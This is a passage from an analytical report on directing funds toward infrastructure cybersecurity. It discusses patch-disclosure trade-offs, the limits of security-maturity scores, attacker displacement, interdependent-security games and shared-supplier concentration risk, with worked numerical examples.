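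Publishing a fix also tells attackers where the flaw was. Claude Mythos exploited one such flaw within 31 minutes, and criminals with weaker tools often needed less than a week even in 2023. Suppose that 10% of machines stay unpatched and attackers exploit 5% of published flaws. Publication then exposes an expected 0.5% of machines, ignoring the first few weeks. Publishing a fix therefore lowers the risk if attackers had more than a 0.5% chance of finding and using the flaw on their own, which seems likely for important software. If attackers are certain to exploit the published flaw, that threshold rises to 10%, and it is much less clear whether publishing a fix lowers the risk for old equipment that owners rarely update.

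For such equipment, the program should pay for installing the patch as well as writing it. In the example, cutting the unpatched share from 10% to 2% removes four-fifths of the exposure that publication creates. Paying for installation would raise the cost per flaw fixed, but it would probably also raise the loss averted per dollar.

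## What security-maturity scores do and do not measure

A funder who distrusts counts of fixed flaws may turn to maturity scores, which are broader ratings of how developed an organization's security practices are. Operators use these scores to find weaknesses and plan improvements. A funder could go further and pay for whatever raises the scores most per dollar, but that makes sense only if a higher score reliably means a smaller expected loss.

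### How an organization gets its score

The Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2) comes from the US energy industry. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* page lists version 2.1 as the latest, with more than 350 practices in ten domains, such as asset management, access control and incident response.

Under the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, Version 2.1* (2022), an organization earns a separate maturity indicator level (MIL) in each domain. At MIL1 it performs the initial practices, though perhaps only through one employee's initiative. At MIL2 it performs more practices, documents its procedures and gives the work enough money and staff. At MIL3 it also has policies that govern the work, assigns responsibility to named people and tracks whether the work is effective. To reach a level in a domain, the organization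 must perform every practice at that level and below. An organization that doesn't meet MIL1 is at MIL0.

The Department of Energy's *Version 2.1 Self-Evaluation Cheat Sheet* gives four possible answers for each practice: Fully, Largely, Partially or Not Implemented. Fully and Largely both count as performing the practice.

Suppose an electricity distributor is grading itself on a MIL2 practice that calls for an inventory including any equipment an attacker could exploit. Its inventory covers the control servers but omits some contractors' laptops. The Department of Energy's *C2M2 Self Evaluation Guide* suggests asking staff how many actions they would need to take to complete the practice. If they name only one, adding the laptops, the answer is Largely Implemented and the practice counts toward MIL2. If they name three, they have to decide between Largely and Partially Implemented, and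 Partially doesn't count. If the distributor performs every other practice up to MIL2, that decision determines whether the whole domain is rated MIL2 or MIL1.

The Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is looser. Version 2.0 describes four tiers: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive (NIST, 2024). Managers choose a tier to aim for, and staff compare the organization with the tier's description, without a checklist that determines the result. If the distributor knows that contractors' laptops are a risk but deals with them case by case, it fits Tier 2, Risk Informed, which describes organizations that know about supplier risks but don't act on them consistently or formally. Applying one written rule to every contractor would move it toward Tier 3.

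### Maturity, compliance, ratings and outcomes

Three other measures often get confused with maturity. The table shows what each might record about the same distributor.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity score | How developed its practices are, usually in its own judgment | MIL2 in asset management |
| Compliance | Whether it meets a list of requirements | It keeps the inventory its regulator demands |
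| Outside-in security rating | What a rating company can see by scanning from the internet | Two remote-login pages are open to anyone |
| Measured outcome | The harm that occurred | One six-hour outage, costing $4 million |

Compliance and actual security can move in opposite directions. The Atlantic Council gives the example of NIST's older password guidance, which recommended complex characters and frequent resets. Many users responded with small, predictable changes to their old passwords, so a company could comply fully and still have passwords that were easy to guess. NIST later dropped the advice.

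### The case for using scores anyway

Maturity scores already exist, take about a day of staff time, and cover a whole operation, including internal controls that no outside scan can detect. Estimates of catastrophic loss averted are much harder to obtain.

Ranking projects by maturity levels gained per dollar assumes that a higher score reflects better practice, that better practice reduces losses, that this holds for catastrophic losses as well as routine ones, and that a one-level gain is worth about the same wherever it happens. If any of these assumptions is false, the ranking can be wrong even if assessors score honestly.

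### Whether scores reflect practice

The people who grade a practice are often the people who run it. They know it best but may be the last to notice that it doesn't work. The workshop format also leaves little time to check. The Department of Energy recommends at least eight hours to cover all ten domains, and eight hours allows less than a minute and a half per practice. Participants settle each answer by consensus, meaning one that everyone can support even if some think it is wrong.

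A 2019 audit of a similar system gives reason for caution. The US Defense Department's inspector general found that the contractors it examined did not consistently use controls, such as multi-factor authentication, that a federal standard required for protecting sensitive data. The department has since introduced independent assessments for many contractors. Misreporting is not always dishonest. Marsh McLennan's clients, for example, gave their target times for patching rather than their actual times.

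C2M2 users have less reason to exaggerate than contractors do. The Department of Energy never collects or shares the results of the self-evaluations it facilitates, so an inflated score brings no benefit from the government. This is probably the best arrangement for an operator that wants to find its own weaknesses.

Even an accurate score is a coarse summary of a company's practices. The domain covering management of the security program has 2 practices at MIL1, 13 more at MIL2 and 9 more at MIL3. A company that performs both MIL1 practices and 12 of the 13 added at MIL2 is rated MIL1, the same as a company that performs only the two MIL1 practices. The first company can move up a level by adding one practice, while the second could add 12 and stay at MIL1.

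Outside-in ratings avoid self-grading, and the rating company can update them every day, but they can't show whether a company has ever restored its control software from a backup.

### Whether better practice means smaller losses

Some evidence suggests that scores reflect risk. Bitsight, which sells outside-in ratings, reported with Marsh McLennan in 2022 that organizations with worse ratings had more incidents. Coalition's data on exposed login pages and the lower claims rate among organizations with Cyber Essentials certification also support this.

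Other evidence is less encouraging. Size explained far more of the abuse at web-hosting companies than security indicators did, and in the Israeli survey, controls appeared to help only after a statistical correction. Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed security and insurance professionals for *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*. They found little scientific evidence of clear ways to measure how effective controls are. Organizations often chose controls because a regulator or law required them, and many poorly understood how to measure whether those controls worked.

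Nobody seems to have tested whether organizations with higher C2M2 levels have lower losses. Organizations' answers are confidential, which encourages honesty but also makes such a test difficult. To reach MIL3, an organization must track how effective its own work is, but its level is the same whether it finds that the work prevents many incidents or few.

A score can also predict losses without being a good guide to what spending will achieve. Suppose well-run utilities are at MIL3 and have a 4% yearly chance of a serious incident, while badly run ones are at MIL1 and have a 10% chance. The gap is three percentage points per level, and an insurer can use it to set prices, whatever causes it. But if the gap comes from the quality of the staff, a funder who pays a badly run utility to write the missing policies and procedures may raise its score by two levels without reducing its risk.

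The best argument for those policies and procedures is that they make practices last. The Department of Energy reasons that the more deeply an organization builds an activity into its operations, the more likely it is to keep doing it under stress. This is plausible, especially for recovery, because a restoration that depends on one engineer's memory fails if she is on leave when the attack comes. But the benefit depends on whether staff use the written procedures, and a drill would test that better than a self-evaluation.

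### Whether the relation holds for catastrophes

As with single controls, the insurance evidence covers routine losses and is almost no guide to catastrophic ones. C2M2 also grades only one organization, or one part of it, at a time. Its third-party domain covers how well a company manages its suppliers, but a high level there doesn't show whether hundreds of other companies depend on the same supplier.

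The relation between maturity scores and catastrophic risk probably differs between the domains that an overall score combines. Incident response includes backups, spare equipment and continuity plans, which limit the harm from almost any attack. Workforce management includes vetting and training staff, which matter less once a worm is inside the network.

Directly testing whether operators with higher scores have fewer disruptions would take a long time, even for events much smaller than a catastrophe. Suppose low-scoring operators have a 2% yearly chance of a serious disruption and high-scoring operators have a 1% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 2,300 operator-years of records in each group, which would take nearly 12 years with 200 operators per group. For $10 billion events, no realistic number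 of operators would be enough.

### Why a level has no fixed size

Maturity levels are ordinal. MIL2 is above MIL1, but the model doesn't define the step from MIL1 to MIL2 as equal in value to the step from MIL2 to MIL3. Averaging the levels treats all steps as equal.

Suppose two utilities have scored themselves in all ten domains. One of them, South, has a single weak practice, keeping tested backups, which is only partly in place and holds its incident-response domain at MIL0.

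| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Domains at MIL3 | 0 | 2 |
| Domains at MIL2 | 10 | 7 |
| Domains at MIL0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average level | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Time to recover from an attack that erases its systems | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Harm at $1.5 billion a week | $3 billion | $12 billion |

The averages match, but only South's outage would be a catastrophic loss. Suppose $1 million a year could pay either to complete South's backups, which would raise its incident response to MIL1, or to add policies and assign responsibilities at North, which would raise its workforce management to MIL3. Either project would add 0.1 to the utility's average. If working backups cut South's recovery to two weeks, and the yearly chance of such an attack is 0.1%, the South project would avert an expected $9 million in losses a year, while the North project might avert almost nothing.

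Using the lowest level instead of the average would have flagged South. But it would have given the same score to a utility at MIL0 in all ten domains and to one whose only gap was in training records.

Even the ranking by levels gained per dollar depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one project costs $2 million and takes a utility from MIL0 to MIL2, and another costs $1.5 million and takes a different utility from MIL2 to MIL3. With levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and 3, the projects gain 1.0 and 0.67 points per million dollars. If the levels were numbered 0, 1, 4 and 9, which keeps them in the same order, the gains would be 2.0 and 3.3, and the second project would rank first. The model provides no basis for choosing between the two sets of numbers.

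Large companies face the same problem when they combine scores from several divisions. The Department of Energy describes a gas company with production, pipeline and distribution divisions, and lists three ways to combine their levels in each domain. If production and pipeline are at MIL3 and distribution is at MIL0, the lowest level is 0, the simple average is 2, and an average weighted 60% to distribution and 20% to each of the others is 1.2. The department warns that a combined score can mislead, and suggests reporting the range when divisions differ a lot.

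NIST's tiers are even harder to compare across organizations. In a quick-start guide, NIST (2024) lets organizations customize the tier descriptions, write new ones or use a set they already have, so two companies at Tier 3 may have met quite different standards. NIST encourages moving up a tier when risks or legal requirements are greater, or when a cost-benefit analysis favors it. The analyst therefore has to estimate the benefit separately instead of inferring it from the change in tier.

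### What happens when scores become targets

The Department of Energy reports that organizations often aim too high because they believe they need the highest maturity levels in every domain to be effective. This can raise costs relative to performance. The department says that implementing a practice only partly, or not at all, can be perfectly reasonable.

Attaching money to scores would make this worse. If a grant program paid utilities $500,000 for each level they gained, a utility would look for domains where a single missing practice held it back, and fix the cheapest. This might be a procedure that a consultant could write in a week, while the utility postponed $5 million of network segmentation. Even more cheaply, staff could reconsider an answer of Partially Implemented and change it to Largely Implemented, and the program would record a gain even though no system had changed.

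Independent assessors would stop the second trick but not the first, because a newly written procedure does exist. Assessment also costs money that could otherwise pay for hardening. If operators knew their scores affected their funding, they would have a reason to hide weaknesses from assessors and perhaps from their own managers.

Companies are more likely to report security-maturity scores honestly if the scores stay confidential, but outsiders then can't check them against losses. A trusted third party could hold the scores, match them with later incidents and publish only the totals. The Department of Energy already describes using shared, anonymized results to compare companies within an industry. Adding loss data to those shared results would be more useful than comparing companies.

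### The state of outcome measurement

Governments would need statistics on harm to validate or replace security-maturity scores. The US government has moved slowly toward collecting them. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended outcome measures for eight initiatives to share threat information. According to GAO, the Office of the National Cyber Director accepted the finding but disagreed with the recommendation.

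The next year, GAO's *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024) found the same gap in the national strategy as a whole. The office replied to this audit that the field had no such measures, although its staff acknowledged their value, CyberScoop reported. The office then agreed to GAO's recommendation, but said it would apply outcome measures "to the extent that validated measures exist", which leaves the work of validating them to someone else. GAO still listed the recommendation as open after an update from the office in February 2025.

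Estimates of cybercrime losses differ too much to show whether a national program cut losses by 10%. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official put the yearly worldwide cost at $8.4 trillion in 2022 and more than $23 trillion by 2027. The 2022 figure is about eight times the estimate by Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun.

The Atlantic Council proposes adding consistent measures of harm to existing reporting rules and having victims update their figures as they learn more. It also proposes that a single federal body collect and publish the results, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for unemployment. The updates matter most for catastrophic losses, because almost nobody knows the cost of a large attack in its first week.

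Britain's experience shows that a legal duty to report does not guarantee complete incident data. Since 2018, the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations have required operators of essential services to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services. For *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations as a Mandatory Cybersecurity Reporting Regime*, Ali and Hicks (2026) sent freedom-of-information requests to each regulator. The resulting counts total 103 reports for 2024, 30 of them about cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, handled 89 incidents it classed as significant or highly significant in the year to August 2024.

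The gap of 59 is not a count of missing reports, because the two periods differ and the Centre's figure isn't limited to operators covered by the regulations. But the details support Ali and Hicks's conclusion that the regime captures too little. They obtained some description of the attack in 16 of the 30 cases. The water regulator for England and Wales refused to give even broad categories, citing national security. England's health department had no record of how the attackers got in.

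Incident counts are hard to interpret, partly because a single event can produce many reports. Five of the seven cyber incidents in Scottish health care involved a breach at one supplier. The energy sector reported no incidents in 2024, which could mean that its defenses were good, that attackers weren't trying to cause outages, or that one year is too short to tell. The rules also cover only disruption, so a state group that broke into a grid operator's network and waited there would cause no reportable incident until it acted, although its presence would greatly raise the expected loss.

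In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission has since late 2023 required listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents, generally within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA had already postponed that rule from 2025 to 2026.

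The 2022 law could help connect security practices with losses, because it calls for reports to describe the defenses victims had in place. But reports from victims alone would have the same gap as At-Bay's figures on Akira's victims, so a useful system would also ask the same questions of a sample of operators that had no incident.

### Uses that survive the objections

Scores remain useful within a single organization. An operator that grades itself every year with the same participants can see which practices have lapsed, and its managers get a summary they can discuss without technical training. The individual answers are more valuable than the levels because an answer such as "Backups: Partially Implemented" identifies a specific repair, while a level such as "MIL0 in incident response" could call for any of several.

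A low score can also help a funder decide which operators to inspect. The Department of Energy designed MIL1 so that a company of any size could reach it in every domain, so an important operator at MIL0 is worth visiting. A high score is weaker evidence, since the grading may have been generous, and an operator whose failure would be catastrophic should be inspected even if it scores well.

To estimate risk reduction per dollar, the funder should look at the practice behind the score and identify which term of the formula it changes. South's completed backups reduce the harm from a successful attack, so the input to measure is recovery time. Timed restoration drills before and after the grant would measure the change within a year, even if the utility's average level rose by only 0.1.

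## Attackers who switch targets and systems that depend on one another

A timed restoration drill can measure what a grant achieved at one utility. But adding up these results across a program can give the wrong total, because attackers may switch from a hardened utility to a less protected one, and utilities that depend on each other or share a supplier can fail together.

### Treating the threat as a fixed number

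Many methods for deciding which US infrastructure to protect score each target with a product of three numbers.

*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

In the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. The formula for expected yearly loss is almost the same, but it uses the number of attempts instead of the probability of an attack. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, examined methods of this kind at the US Department of Homeland Security and argued that their scores can't show how best to divide a budget. One reason is that the threat depends partly on what the defender does. Intelligent attackers adapt to the defenses they find, so an analyst who lowers the estimate of a target's vulnerability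 but leaves its threat unchanged may overestimate how much risk the measure removes.

Cox also objects that the formula ignores correlations among the three numbers. Suppose attackers try once a year to shut down each of two water companies, and success would do equal harm at either. At East, an attempt has a 30% chance of success all year. At West, it has a 40% chance during the six months when contractors are replacing equipment and no chance in the other six, so the average is 20%. Multiplying the averages puts East first for funding. But attackers who wait for the contractors have a 40% chance at West, so West needs the money more.

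A published ranking can also change what attackers do. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes how attackers can make the defenders' ranking wrong by avoiding whatever the defenders consider most likely, or make any ranking come true, even a random one, by picking whatever the defenders consider most likely to succeed.

Ezell, who had defended the formula, complained that such toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Both points are fair. The examples prove that the formula can rank targets wrongly, but not how often it does. Brown and Cox add that experts' probabilities for what foreign adversaries will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses,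 citing a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Superforecasters have since done much better on short-range political questions, but their records don't cover where a particular group of hackers will strike.

The product is still a sound definition of expected loss, but the threat needs to be estimated again after the defenses change.

### Where displaced attackers go

Suppose a group of attackers will strike whichever of two targets has the higher expected damage. An attack on X would cause an expected $10 billion of damage and an attack on Y would cause $8 billion, so they choose X. Hardening that halves the chance of a successful attack on X cuts the expected damage there to $5 billion. The attackers then switch to Y, so the hardening saves $2 billion, rather than the $5 billion estimated by looking at X alone.

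The values of separate projects also don't sum to the value of doing them together. Halving Y's vulnerability alone saves nothing, because the attackers were going to strike X anyway. Halving both vulnerabilities saves $5 billion, but an analyst who valued the two projects one at a time would get $2 billion for X and nothing for Y.

Adding costs shows what a funder should do instead. Suppose each $10 million a year spent on hardening either target cuts the expected damage from an attack on it by $1 billion, and attackers strike once every 20 years on average. With $50 million a year, the funder can spend everything on X and halve the expected damage there, or spend $35 million on X and $15 million on Y to bring both down to $6.5 billion. The table gives the expected loss averted per dollar under three assumptions about the attackers.

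| Spending | Attackers pick the more damaging target | Attackers pick at random | Attackers always strike X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million on X | $2.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| $35 million on X, $15 million on Y | $3.50 | $2.50 | $3.50 |

An analyst who ignored displacement would report $5.00 for the first plan, which is two and a half times its value against attackers who switch. Splitting the money is better against those attackers and no worse against random ones. If the funder is unsure only about whether the attackers are fixed on X or free to switch, spending everything on X is better only when the funder thinks they are more likely than not to be fixed on it.

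The split plan has its own weakness because the list of targets may be incomplete. If the attackers could also cause $7.5 billion of damage at a target the funder has overlooked, they would go there, and the plan would avert $2.50 per dollar instead of $3.50.

### Models in which the attacker chooses

*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) builds this choice into models of whole systems. In its defender-attacker-defender model, the defender decides which components to protect within a budget. The attacker observes this and disables the unprotected components whose loss would do the most harm. The operator then reroutes power, oil or traffic to limit the damage. The best defense minimizes the harm that the worst attack would still cause after rerouting.

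The model was tested on a standard imaginary electricity grid with 69 power lines, where attackers could cut four lines and defenders could protect eight. Harm was measured as the cost of unmet demand, at $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

| Defense | Harm from the worst attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| Protect the four lines in the worst attack, then the best four others | $538,192 |
| Protect the best eight lines | $421,028 |

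The middle row shows a plan that a sensible planner might choose, and it leaves 28% more harm than the best defense plan. The best defense plan protects only two of the four lines that attackers would cut in the undefended grid. The other two matter mainly in combination with those, and once defenders protect the first two, the attackers' best plan no longer includes cutting the others.

Brown and colleagues also argue against priority lists, in which a larger budget buys the next item. A town that can afford one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the center, but a town that can afford two might put neither there. Similarly, the best way to spend $100 million may not include the purchases that would be best with $50 million. A funder who expects more money later should therefore plan for the larger budget before spending the smaller one, especially when the first purchases are hard to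 undo.

These models assume that attackers know the system perfectly and that protected components are invulnerable. The researchers defend the first assumption as prudent because less well-informed attackers can do no more harm, but that argument only concerns the worst case. The grid figures measure harm per hour if an attack happens, so a funder still needs the probability of an attack to calculate risk reduction per dollar. The models are also hard to solve, and in 2006 the team could solve them for the test grid but not for a full-size one. Alderson, Brown and colleagues later formulated such a model for a transportation network in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (2011).

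*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) studies a more general form of the allocation problem. When protecting one site has no effect on any other, the best allocation follows the same logic as with X and Y: the defender spends on the site attackers find most attractive until it is no more attractive than the next, then hardens both together, and so on until the money runs out. Sites that never become the most attractive get nothing, even if they are vulnerable.

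Powell also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as intelligence work. In cybersecurity, examples include disrupting a criminal group or fixing software that all the targets use. Such spending leaves attackers with no better target to move to. In the example, splitting $50 million between X and Y cuts the worst expected damage by 35%. A measure that cost the same and cut damage at every target by 40% would do better and would also cover targets missing from the funder's list.

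Attackers may also know more than the defender, which is a reason to spread protection more widely. In another example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. If attackers can find out in advance whether B will work, they use B if it will and try A otherwise. Heavy defense against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while lighter defense against both saves 576,000. Without that information, attackers should prefer B, and heavy defense against it seems best. Hackers can often test an attack in advance because they can buy the software they plan to target, and AI agents would make such testing cheaper.

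Secrecy can also help the defender. Brown and colleagues modeled an intruder crossing the US border near Yuma, Arizona. Visible checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter gave an 11% chance of detection. Adding a hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%. They consider the relative results more plausible than the absolute ones and warn that intruders eventually learn about hidden defenses. A company can similarly use monitoring that attackers can't detect from outside, which gives them no reason to attack another company instead.

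Grants work the other way, because governments usually announce them. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) describes the resulting dilemma, in which spending heavily on a weak site reduces the loss if attackers strike it but can also reveal its weakness to them. A program could reduce this problem by publishing its total spending and keeping the list of recipients confidential until the work is complete.

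### How many attackers actually switch

Many attackers don't compare targets as carefully as these models assume. Among the web-hosting companies discussed earlier, size explained far more of the abuse than security indicators did, as one would expect if attackers hit addresses more or less at random. Coalition's data on exposed login pages also suggest that criminals scan widely and attack whatever they find open.

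Other attackers have fixed aims. Russian hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in December 2015 and in 2016, and in 2017 they released NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. They didn't move to another country with a weaker grid, because their purpose was to hurt Ukraine, but within Ukraine they changed both targets and methods. A program that had hardened only the country's substations after 2015 would have done nothing against NotPetya.

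Criminals change methods too, as ransomware groups did when they began stealing data as well as encrypting it. The evidence that hardening pushes attackers to new methods is therefore stronger than the evidence that it pushes them to new victims. The attackers most likely to cause a catastrophe are probably states with fixed aims, so an analyst should worry most that they will find another way to do similar harm to the same country.

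None of this evidence measures displacement directly. A program could do so by choosing at random which applicants to harden first, then checking whether attacks increase on similar organizations nearby that it has not hardened. This test would work for routine attacks but not for catastrophes, which are too rare.

Whether attackers switch also depends on what limits them. In the ransomware model described earlier, a group of ten people has time for about 200 attempts a year. If one firm becomes too hard to attack, the group can spend that time on another. Attackers with enough time for both firms would already be attacking both. Suppose AI lets the group in the example strike X and Y together, causing an expected $18 billion of damage. Halving X's vulnerability now saves the full $5 billion, because the group was already attacking Y.

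So AI could raise the baseline loss while also making it more valuable to harden a single target. The effect would be smaller for attackers with other limits, who would still choose the best target available. For example, a group with an exploit for an unknown flaw may be able to use it only once before defenders write a patch, and a government may be willing to risk retaliation for only one attack.

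### Two firms that can infect each other

Hardening one firm can push attackers toward another that shares no systems with it, but it can also protect a firm whose network connects to its own. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyzes the protective effect with a game between two airlines, each of which can pay to screen its own bags but accepts transferred bags unscreened. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 arrived in a transferred bag.

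Their game applies to two firms with connected networks. Each firm has a 10% chance of a direct loss of $1,000 million, and can eliminate this risk by spending $90 million. (Kunreuther and Heal use a cost of 95.) An unprotected firm also has a 20% chance of passing an attack on to the other firm, whose own spending can't prevent this. This chance can be higher than the chance of a direct loss because attackers may pass through the unprotected firm without harming it. Each firm can suffer the loss only once.

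The table gives each firm's expected cost in millions of dollars, with Firm 1's first.

| | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 invests | 90, 90 | 290, 100 |
| Firm 1 does not | 100, 290 | 280, 280 |

If neither firm invests, each expects to lose $100 million directly and 0.9 × $200 million = $180 million through the other firm. If Firm 2 invests, Firm 1 should too, because investing costs $90 million and prevents an expected loss of $100 million. If Firm 2 doesn't invest, Firm 1 shouldn't either, because investing would raise its total expected cost from $280 million to $290 million. So if both firms invest, or neither does, neither gains by changing its decision alone. Together they spend $180 million if both invest and expect to lose $560 million if neither does.

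Firms can be stuck this way when protection costs between $80 million and $100 million per firm. Below $80 million, each invests whatever the other does. Above $100 million, neither invests unless required to, but both would be better off if both invested, as long as protection costs less than $280 million. At $105 million, for example, their combined cost would be $210 million if both invested, compared with $560 million if neither did.

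A small grant can therefore have a large effect. If a government pays Firm 1 $11 million to invest, Firm 1's cost falls to $79 million and it invests whatever Firm 2 does. Firm 2 then has reason to invest without a grant. The expected loss falls by $560 million, or about $51 per grant dollar. Counting the firms' own money, the reduction is $3.11 per dollar spent. A credible promise to invest from Firm 1 could achieve the same without any grant, so a funder should first ask whether the firms could agree to invest.

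Kunreuther and Heal discuss other ways to reach the better outcome. If each firm has its own insurer and Firm 2 is unprotected, Firm 1's insurer should cut Firm 1's premium by only $80 million if it invests, which doesn't cover the $90 million cost. One insurer covering both firms could require both to invest and cut each premium by $100 million. An industry association could refuse to connect members that lack the protection, as an airline association could refuse bags from airlines that don't screen them.

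The problem gets worse in larger networks. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computers, one unprotected machine can infect all the others. If no other firm invests, the most that a firm should pay for protection is:

*direct chance × loss × (1 − infection chance)^(number of other firms)*

With the same probabilities, the limit is $80 million for two firms, $41 million for five, $13 million for ten and $1.4 million for twenty. In a large network where nobody else is protected, a firm has almost no reason to protect itself, because someone else will probably infect it anyway.

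Real firms differ, so investment by a few of them may be enough to change the others' decisions. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give conditions under which investment by some firms leads the rest to invest too. The natural place for a funder to start is therefore with the firms that can infect the most others.

The game leaves out displacement because it fixes the probability of attack. Suppose Firm 1 invests and all its attackers turn to Firm 2, raising Firm 2's chance of a direct loss to 20%. Firm 2's expected cost is $200 million, compared with $100 million without displacement and $280 million if neither firm had invested. Firm 2 still benefits from Firm 1's investment, but less than half as much as it would without displacement. It also has a stronger reason to invest, since spending $90 million would now avert an expected loss of $200 million.

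### Weakest links, pooled protection and backups

How a group's protection depends on its members determines where the next dollar should go. Economists distinguish several patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Best place for the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: attackers need only one way in | Hospitals with a shared records network | The least secure hospital |
| Total effort: only the sum of everyone's protection matters | Utilities that share spare transformers | Wherever a spare is cheapest |
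| Best shot: harm requires every part to fail | A payments system with an independent backup | Whichever part is cheaper to make very secure |

Suppose an attempt to break into the hospitals' network has a 5% chance of success at each of four hospitals and a 30% chance at a fifth. Attackers who pick the easiest entry have a 30% chance of getting in. Halving the chance at one of the four secure hospitals doesn't affect them, while halving it at the fifth cuts their chance to 15%. Attackers who try all five have a 43% chance of getting into at least one. Halving the chance at a secure hospital reduces this to 41%, and halving it at the fifth reduces it to 31%. A program that aimed to raise the hospitals' average security would count the work at a secure hospital as progress, because the average chance falls from 10% to 9.5%, even though attackers who pick the easiest entry are as likely to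 get in as before.

In a total-effort system, the problem is getting anyone to pay. Suppose a spare transformer costs $5 million a year and averts $20 million a year in expected losses, spread evenly over ten utilities. Each utility gains only $2 million, so none buys the spare alone, although it would avert $4 of loss per dollar spent. This is a clear case for public money or a shared fund.

Hardening can also change how systems depend on one another. Dividing the hospitals' network into segments would confine an intruder to the hospital it broke into. The fifth hospital would still be the easiest to enter, but its weakness would no longer endanger the other four. Segmentation may therefore be the better project when an operator can't improve its weakest member, perhaps because that member runs equipment too old to patch.

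### Ten operators and one supplier

Suppose ten electricity operators each have a 5% yearly chance of an outage from an attack on their own systems, and each outage costs $1 billion. If the outages are independent, the chance that all ten operators have one in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The chance that five or more do is only 0.006%.

Suppose that all ten use one company's software to manage their equipment remotely, and that there is a 2% yearly chance that an attack on this supplier takes down all of them. The chance of a $10 billion event rises from practically zero to 2%. Each operator's chance of an outage rises only from 5% to 6.9%, so anyone studying the operators one at a time would see a modest increase and miss the 2% chance that all ten fail together.

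A funder has $10 million a year. Spending $1 million at each operator halves the risk to that operator's own systems, and spending all $10 million at the supplier halves the 2% risk.

| Project | All loss averted per year | Catastrophic loss averted per year |
|---|---|---|
| Harden the ten operators | about $250 million | almost none |
| Harden the supplier | $100 million | $100 million |

The operators have good reason to pay for the first project themselves, but the supplier, like the payments company earlier, would bear little of the loss that the second project would prevent. Each of the ten operators would gain $10 million a year from a safer supplier, but would gain just as much if only the others contributed.

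Another option is to move five of the ten operators to an unrelated but equally vulnerable supplier. This cuts the chance that all ten fail together from 2% to 0.04%, but raises the chance that at least five fail to about 4%. If each operator's failure causes $1 billion of harm, expected loss doesn't change, and catastrophic loss appears to fall only because of where the threshold is set. The move does reduce harm if simultaneous failures cost more than separate ones. If ten outages together cost $30 billion because neighboring operators can't help, and five cost $7 billion, the expected loss from supplier attacks falls from $600 million to about $286 million a year.

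This benefit depends on the second supplier being unrelated to the first. Two suppliers may run on the same cloud service or include the same open-source component, and their customers may not know it. Pendleton and colleagues note that information and systems are already concentrated in a few very large cloud companies. They also expect AI to replace some of the staff who could step in when a system fails. An operator that had let its control-room staff go could no longer run substations by hand, so the same supplier failure would last longer.

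*A Theory to Quantitatively Estimate and Bound Systemic Cyber Risk* (Pal, Duan and colleagues, 2025) models the total loss an insurer faces when one attack spreads through a supply chain. In one of its cases, the loss at each firm is moderate, but the number of firms affected has a heavy tail because a few suppliers have far more customers than the rest.

Suppose there are 1,000 suppliers, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack that costs every customer $1 million. Ten of them have 10,000 customers each, and the other 990 have ten each. The ten large suppliers contribute $100 million a year to expected loss, and the 990 small ones contribute $9.9 million. So 1% of the suppliers account for 91% of the expected loss and all of the catastrophic loss, although no customer loses more than $1 million in an attack. This concentration would not be visible in claims data on individual firms.

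Pal and colleagues use data on firms' risks and supply networks from the ratings company Bitsight and from Mastercard. They allow for correlated losses, but two of their three cases assume that firms' losses are independent and of the same general kind, on the grounds that firms' computer systems differ. That is a strong assumption for customers running the same software, who may all suffer large losses if recovery proves difficult. The work also concerns the size of the total loss once an attack has spread, so it doesn't give the yearly chance of an attack on a supplier.

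They also report that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the large US companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Insurers therefore have little incentive to press shared suppliers to improve. A government could begin by requiring operators to report their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, to find out which ones the most operators share. This information is much easier to collect than probabilities.

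### Failures that spread between sectors

An outage at the electricity operators would also stop telephone networks, trains and banks. Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues estimated such effects by adapting input-output analysis, the economist Wassily Leontief's method for tracing what each industry buys from the others. Their model tracks each sector's inoperability, the share of its normal output that it can't produce.

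*inoperability of a sector = direct damage + sum over other sectors of (dependence on that sector × its inoperability)*

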